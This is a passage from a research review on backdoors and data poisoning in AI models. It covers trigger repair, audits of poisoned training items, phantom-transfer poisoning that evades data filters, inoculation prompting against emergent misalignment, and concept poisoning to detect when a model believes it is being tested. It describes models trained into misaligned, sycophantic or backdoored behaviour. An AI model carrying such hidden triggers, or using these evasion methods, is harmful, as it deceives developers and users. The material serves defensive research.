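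L_pred is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If this divergence is at most ε, adding the trigger can't change the probability of any label by more than √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. The bound holds only for text pairs whose divergence is at most ε, so it guarantees nothing about a trigger that the developer failed to reconstruct.

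The researchers tested the method in 45 settings, combining five language models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. They measured accuracy on test texts that all contained the trigger, and compared it with the accuracy of a model retrained only on clean data. The method came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method did in 30 of the 45 settings. The two methods were within one point of each other in 30 settings, though not exactly the same ones, so the advantage was often small.

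Counting only the triggered negative reviews that a model calls positive can make a repair look better than it is. On short film reviews, with a sentence structure as the trigger and "positive" as the attacker's label, the Llama-2 model repaired with the new method called 20% of triggered negative reviews positive. A competing method reduced this to 6%, but its overall accuracy on triggered reviews was 67%, compared with 79% for both the new method and the retrained model. Since the two classes are almost equal in size, the competing method must have called about 60% of the triggered *positive* reviews negative, so the trigger still affected the model but in the opposite direction. That method's results varied a lot between runs, so the 60% is only a rough average.

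The new method had the lower rate of flips to the attacker's label in only 17 of the 45 settings, and it failed badly in some settings. With the sentence-structure trigger, the repaired Mistral model got 47% of triggered news items right, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. The best competing method did no better than the new one on this test.

All of this depends on knowing or reconstructing the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the first two steps worked, so it's unclear whether the failures came from poor reconstruction or from the retraining. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a training method meant to neutralise backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It also points out that removing words that correlate with the label, as z-score filtering does, works only for classification, because other training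 data have no labels to count.

### Deleting suspect items and retraining

An audit gives each training item a suspicion score, and the developer deletes the highest-scoring items before training. Researchers usually rate audits by how well the scores separate poisoned items from clean ones. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) retrained a model on the items that remained after each audit and measured how well the attack still worked.

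One unusual attack changes only labels. The attacker relabels 1,500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, chosen so that training on them has much the same effect as training on images with a trigger. The trigger itself never appears in the training data, so no search of that data for markers could find it. Yet in one version, the trained model classified 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as "deer" at test time.

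All the audits in the comparison below used DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the dataset's labels. One audit checks whether an image's label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.967 with DINOv2, but only 0.546, little better than chance, with the poisoned model's internal representations. The poisoned model had already learned to fit the false labels, so they looked normal in its representations.

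The table compares five audits on an attack that makes a model classify dogs as cats. Each audit deleted 2,728 images. With no images deleted, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. A model trained on correct labels misclassified dogs as cats 6.1% of the time.

| Audit | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours with a different label | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Similarity to neighbours with another label | 0.971 | 56.9% |
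| Similarity to another class's average | 0.951 | 23.0% |
| The same, with outliers left out of the averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning, a published method | 0.959 | 67.3% |

The two audits with the lowest AUROC produced the safest models. AUROC reflects the ranking of all 50,000 images, but only the top 2,728 affect what the developer deletes. The area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was a better guide to safety, though it still ranked the last two class-average audits in the wrong order (0.673 and 0.727). That small reversal may be noise, since retraining with different random seeds moved the attack's success rate by about 2.5 points. The gap between Confident Learning and the class-average audits is far too large to be noise.

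Finding more poisoned items also stopped helping after a point. Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who knew about the class-average audit and chose labels to evade it. One audit then caught 45% of the false labels and another caught 28%, but after retraining the attack succeeded 22.2% and 24.2% of the time, respectively, and with three runs that difference could be due to chance. The class-average audit was the best in the table, but it was easier to evade than the simple neighbour check. In a separate test that capped suspicion scores, the attacker could place 579 false labels under the cap on the class-average audit but only 5 on the neighbour check. When the attacker targeted the class-average audit, that audit caught 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour check caught 58.5% of them.

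Deletion also shrinks the training set. On the truck attack, SPECTRE, an earlier defence, cut the success rate to 1% but deleted 10,000 images. The class-average audit cut it to 0.2% by deleting 2,981, and the retrained model was more accurate.

### Starting from a few verified examples

These audits look for labels that don't fit the image, so they don't help when an attacker leaves the labels correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a few items that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 it used 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones in total.

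That is far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares images. A network trained on a different collection turns every image into a list of numbers, and the suspicion score of image i is

g_i = Σ exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ exp(τ s_ij),

where the sums run over the verified images, s_ij is the similarity between images i and j, and g_j is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ determines how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE deletes any image that scores 0.5 or more. With 20 clean and two poisoned examples, an image equally similar to all of them scores only 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, its similarity to the poisoned pair must be high enough to outweigh ten times as many clean images.

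SAGE worked best against attacks that use no marker and aim to make a model misclassify one particular image. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average in every CIFAR-10 setting, and the attacks' success rates fell from 15–100% to at most 5%. It deleted less than 2% of the training set, though a third to a half of the deleted images were clean.

The results for clean-label backdoors, which do use a trigger, were weaker.

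| Backdoor attack | Success before | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

Another defence, FLARE, reduced all four attack success rates to below 11%, but it discarded so much data that the retrained models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly, compared with more than 92% for SAGE's models. Against the three Wicked attacks, SAGE achieved the lowest attack success rate of any defence that left a usable model.

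The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly deleted about 200 clean images when given the same number of clean examples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were picked at random, probably because images from a poorly represented class had few clean examples to resemble. The two poisoned examples that SAGE requires are harder to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this kind, so a developer may have no verified poisoned examples until after an attack is discovered.

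### Phantom transfer

Rewriting and deletion both rely on the harmful signal being in some identifiable part of the data, which seems not to be the case for the poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The data consist of everyday requests with short, harmless-looking answers, but models trained on them come to favour a particular person, country or religion. The effect carried over between models from different developers and survived all 11 data-cleaning methods tested, with a few exceptions for particular targets.

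A check for unusual word frequencies caught every poisoned item and flagged no clean ones when the data contained an ordinary planted trigger word. But on the phantom-transfer data, no filter in the main comparison caught more than 6% of the poisoned items, not even a language model that the researchers had told exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured. The filters flagged similar shares of clean data, so they were barely detecting the poison.

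The table shows how often the trained models named the target when asked for their favourite leader, country or religion. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The first column for each model shows a control in which the researchers deleted a random 10% of the data.

| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, informed filter | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, control | GPT-4.1 mini, informed filter | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
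|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

In the smaller model, paraphrasing cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets, so Draganov and colleagues understate the effect when they call the reductions marginal. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of about 10 points could be chance. Still, most of the rates remain far above those of a clean model, even though another language model had rewritten every answer.

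Nobody has identified what in the text produces the effect. The researchers suggest that models may share associations between subtle patterns of wording and the targets, which would spread the signal thinly over thousands of answers. This fits their finding that open-ended requests produced the effect better than narrow factual ones, because a wider choice of words leaves more room for such patterns.

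The effect also depended on the share of poisoned data, unlike that of the trigger in the Llama experiment above. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean items worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which was also 40% poisoned. The two experiments probably differ because clean answers directly counter a general bias but provide no evidence against a rule that applies only when a trigger is present. The main experiments used only poisoned data, so they don't show that poisoning a small part of a large dataset would have the same effect.

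The researchers also made a version in which mentioning Reagan made the models favour Catholicism, and neither the informed filter nor paraphrasing reliably prevented it. Testing the finished model was more promising for the simpler attack, which trained models to favour Reagan. When the researchers asked these models about their preferences, a second language model flagged a problem in every test, compared with 30% for a clean control. The same questions were much less effective on the version with a trigger.

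## Can a defender plant a marker and take it away at deployment?

A developer can also link a marker to an unwanted behaviour on purpose, then leave the marker out when the model is in use. Suppose a company has thousands of good answers to customers' questions, but the answers also flatter the customers. A model trained on them would learn to be helpful and to flatter. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding a system prompt to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You flatter the user." The developer fine-tunes the model as usual and deploys it without the prompt. If the method works, the deployed model is helpful without flattering.

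The prompt has the same role as the date in the film reviews, except that here the developer wants the model to lose a behavior, flattery, when the marker is removed. The result resembles a backdoor whose trigger the developer chose and doesn't intend to use.

### Spanish, capital letters and owls

Tan and colleagues first tried to separate two traits that always occurred together. They rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. Without inoculation, the model answered in capitalised Spanish, even on unrelated requests. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish.", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals. A prompt asking for capitals had the opposite effect. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model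 used Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the prompt to only the Spanish half made it answer in French.

Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn capitalisation less well, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B didn't have this problem, but its behaviour depended on the wording of the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, it answered in capitalised English 35% of the time under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and 75% of the time when the researchers added "Be concise."

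A more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad habit makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues produced it by training models on insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced it in all three cases, and also worked in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so inoculation had blocked the habit's spread to other subjects without removing the habit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

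Inoculation can also weaken an attacker's backdoor. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure code samples that contained a trigger with 6,000 secure ones that didn't. They added a prompt saying that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained "an unusual token". The trigger lost most of its effect, although the prompt didn't name it and the researchers didn't need to know which examples were poisoned. Prompts that didn't mention an unusual token worked much less well. A developer therefore has to guess what kind of rule the attacker planted, but not the exact marker.

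The method even worked against subliminal learning. GPT-4.1 named the owl its favourite animal about 10% of the time, and 25% of the time after training on number lists from an owl-loving copy of itself. Inoculation prompts that mentioned owls, including one about hating them, prevented the increase, but a prompt about loving birds in general did not. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program developed inoculation in parallel, using prompts that instructed a model to cheat on the test cases for its code.

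### Less to learn, or a learned condition?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. As in gradient starvation, an item the model already predicts well barely changes the weights. Suppose the probability p that a model answers in Spanish is 1% normally and 90% when it is told to. The prompt then cuts the pressure to learn Spanish, 1 − p, from 0.99 to 0.10, while the capitals remain as surprising as before.

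This explains why the prompt's meaning matters. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not. An inoculation prompt, on this account, has to describe a concept the model has already learned, while an attacker's trigger can be a meaningless string.

Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), describe another mechanism, which they call conditionalization. If every training example contains the same prompt, even an arbitrary one, a model can learn to show its new traits only when that prompt is present. This can suppress the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next restored the wanted trait but also brought back more of the unwanted one. Some of inoculation's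 apparent success may therefore come from testing a model in a context unlike its training. This can't explain all of that success, since in the experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models, prompts that asked for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

The distinction matters for safety because a model that has learned to show a trait only under a certain condition still has the trait, and some other prompt may meet that condition. The risk is lower if the model hardly acquired the trait, which may happen when it had little to learn about it.

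Suppressing a trait may also not be enough. A sycophantic model tends to agree with a user's false claims, and correcting this means getting it to give the right answer instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculated models rarely gave the right answer to questions about greatest common divisors.

### Traits that come back

The main objection to inoculation is that the model still learns the trait but shows it only when a cue is present. Tan and colleagues found evidence of this when they gave the inoculated insecure-code models the prompt "You are evil" and the misaligned answers returned. That result alone is weak evidence, because the prompt asks for bad behaviour. But some of the misaligned answers also returned with the prompt "You write secure code", which does not ask for bad behaviour.

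In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of harmless prompts. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models then gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The highest rate across the prompts tested was 31%. Neither the original model nor models trained on secure code gave misaligned answers under the harmless prompts, so the inoculated training must have been responsible.

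Dubiński and colleagues got their strangest results from a dataset in which 90 answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, for example by naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction, which acts as a trigger, and the dataset also contains 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name at most 1% of the time when tested with no system prompt. They left one of the other three out of later tests because inoculation had failed.

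With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models. This fits the earlier finding that models can respond to fragments and variants of a trigger, since a negation shares most of its words with the original. An inoculation prompt about a well-known 20th-century person worked better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect. Two prompts are too few to determine what makes one safer than another.

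Training a model on its own answers, rather than another model's, can help. Dubiński and colleagues used a prompt that asked models for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on another model's answers, restoring the prompt produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When it was trained on its own answers, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts had no effect. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also cut DeepSeek's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

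These differences may partly explain why inoculation looks better in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and report that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. That study used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, here including written reasoning. But the researchers tested the model without the inoculation prompt, so the results don't show what misbehavior, if any, would return with it.

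Diluting bad data also leaves cues. GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes, gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user was bored on a road trip. The recipes had no added prompt, so fish had become the marker. Training on harmless conversations after the bad data worked much better. After 10,000 of them, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even under a prompt that resembled a coding task.

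### Showing the model what to do without the prompt

When every training example contains the inoculation prompt, the model sees no examples of how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called stratified inoculation prompting. It needs a small set of clean examples, which have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. In the main experiments, about 250 of the 5,000 examples (5%) were clean. The method repeats the clean examples until they make up 25% of the training set, and pairs them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. The other 75% keep the inoculation prompt.

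The varied prompts are of four kinds: neutral prompts such as "Be helpful.", irrelevant facts such as how long honey keeps, requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and instructions not to follow the inoculation prompt.

This should work for the same reason as homeopathic learning, where the clean examples show the same content without the inoculation prompt or the unwanted trait. The model therefore learns to associate the trait with the prompt. Here the developer uses that effect to narrow the cue.

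Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six pairs of traits and scored the unwanted trait in each pair from 0 to 100. The table shows the average score under six kinds of prompt that don't request the unwanted trait. Both inoculation methods used the same clean examples, but ordinary inoculation added its prompt to those examples and didn't repeat them. The last column is for models trained on a full-sized set of clean examples, which a developer in this position wouldn't have.

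| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | Introducing itself | Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | French | Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Historical context | Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
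| OLMo 2 (32B) | Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Advice that depends on circumstances | Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The models trained on clean data don't score zero either, so they are a fairer baseline than zero. On average, ordinary inoculation scores 37 points above them, and stratified inoculation scores 7 points above them. Most of those 7 points come from the financial advice, where the stratified model is still far worse than one trained on clean data.

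Moving the clean examples from the inoculation prompt to a single ordinary assistant prompt lowered the average score from 53 to 43, but raised the score for poetic style from 20 to 30. Using varied prompts lowered the average to 35, and repeating the examples as well lowered it to 22. Repeating the clean examples while keeping the inoculation prompt on every example also helped, but less than the full method.

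The wanted traits also mostly survived better than under ordinary inoculation. The score for French rose from 53 to 71, although that for technical terms fell from 88 to 80.

A developer could instead discard the mixed examples and train on the 250 clean ones about twenty times over. This suppressed the unwanted traits slightly better than stratified inoculation did, but it achieved only 91% of the gain in wanted traits that a full clean dataset gives, while stratified inoculation achieved 97%. It also badly damaged the financial model, and the researchers had to discard 287 of that model's 600 answers as too garbled or uncertain to score. The advantage of stratified inoculation is therefore that it keeps more of what the mixed examples teach.

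Emergent misalignment was also lower in the stratified models than under ordinary inoculation in the three set-ups with harmful advice. The rate fell from 28.5% to 12.6% for financial advice, from 29.3% to 10.6% for medical advice and from 11.0% to 2.1% for extreme sports. These rates include only coherent answers. In the financial set-up, only 36% of the stratified models' answers were coherent, so the 12.6% rate is weak evidence about the rest.

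### When the clean examples aren't clean

Stratified inoculation depends on sorting the examples correctly, and one of the two possible mistakes does much more harm than the other. Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put examples in the wrong group and measured the average score for the unwanted traits. With no mistakes, that score is 22.4.

| Share of the group misclassified | Unwanted trait in the "clean" group | Clean examples in the inoculated group |
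|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

If 5% of the clean group is misclassified, it contains about 12 bad examples. The method repeats each of them five times under prompts that don't ask for the trait, which directly trains the model to show it in ordinary use. If half the group is misclassified, the result is worse than ordinary inoculation. Clean examples that end up under the inoculation prompt do almost no harm.

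A developer should therefore accept an example as clean only when there is little doubt about it, even if few examples qualify. Repeating the clean examples makes this practical, and it helped even when they made up only 1% of the data. But the researchers chose the misclassified examples at random. A real classifier would probably miss the subtle cases, such as medical advice that sounds careful but is wrong, and they didn't test that kind of error.

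### What remains behind the prompt

Stratified inoculation narrows the range of prompts that trigger the trait but doesn't remove the trait. In the French set-up, the inoculation prompt still produced a score of 91 for capital letters, while other requests for capitals produced 14. In the harmful-advice set-ups, the most effective harmless prompts had the same structure as the inoculation prompt. For a model inoculated with "You give reckless financial advice.", one such prompt is "You give thorough financial advice."

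Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to limit this remaining access. First, they replaced some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The trait weakened roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the bad answers left about half of the trait. Second, they added a password. In the bad examples, the inoculation prompt came with a condition that it applies only when the nonsense word "dziew" is present, and some clean examples had wrong passwords. A company could then delete "dziew" from users' messages before they reach the model.

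The password controlled access to the trait well, but not perfectly. With the inoculation prompt and the right password, the score for dangerous medical advice was 97. With a wrong password or none, it was at most 32. But the right password raised it to 55 even under an ordinary assistant prompt. Training with passwords also made the trait stronger when the right password was present. In the financial set-up, the inoculation prompt and password together gave 77% misaligned answers, compared with 67% for the inoculation prompt in a matching model trained without passwords.

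It is still unclear whether stratified inoculation prevents traits from returning in the way Dubiński and colleagues found. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated one of those experiments, on a model that had shown little misalignment under harmless prompts in the original study. They counted 5 misaligned answers out of 742 with ordinary inoculation and 6 out of 731 with the stratified method, too few to compare the two methods. They also didn't search systematically for prompts that bring a trait back.

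Such a search amounts to an insertion test in which the candidate markers are system prompts. The nine categories of test prompt in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which replaces the inoculation prompt with a removable set of weights, are a useful starting list. They include unrelated prompts, negations of the inoculation prompt, prompts with the same sentence structure, and harmless prompts that share its keywords. A developer who tests an inoculated model only without a system prompt has run the removal test but not the insertion test.

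### Planting an association to read a model's judgement

Developers can also use a technique called concept poisoning, in which they plant an association to find out how a model classifies something. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model treats a conversation as a test or as real use. Asking the model may be unreliable, so the developer trains it on texts in which the word "marigold" often follows descriptions of tests and rarely follows descriptions of real use. The developer then shows the model a new conversation and measures the probability it gives to "marigold". A high probability suggests that the model treats the conversation as a test.

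The word "marigold" is a marker that the developer reads in the output instead of adding to the input. Like any other label cue, it can mislead, because the model may have linked it to something that accompanies tests, such as multiple-choice questions. The developer therefore needs to check it on conversations already known to be tests or real, including tests without multiple-choice questions and real conversations with them. The developer could use a copy of the model trained without the association to measure how probable the word already was.

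Some planted associations also work less well than others. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish, then used "You are Alice." and "You are Bob." as inoculation prompts. The Bob prompt worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was much weaker than a request for capitals.
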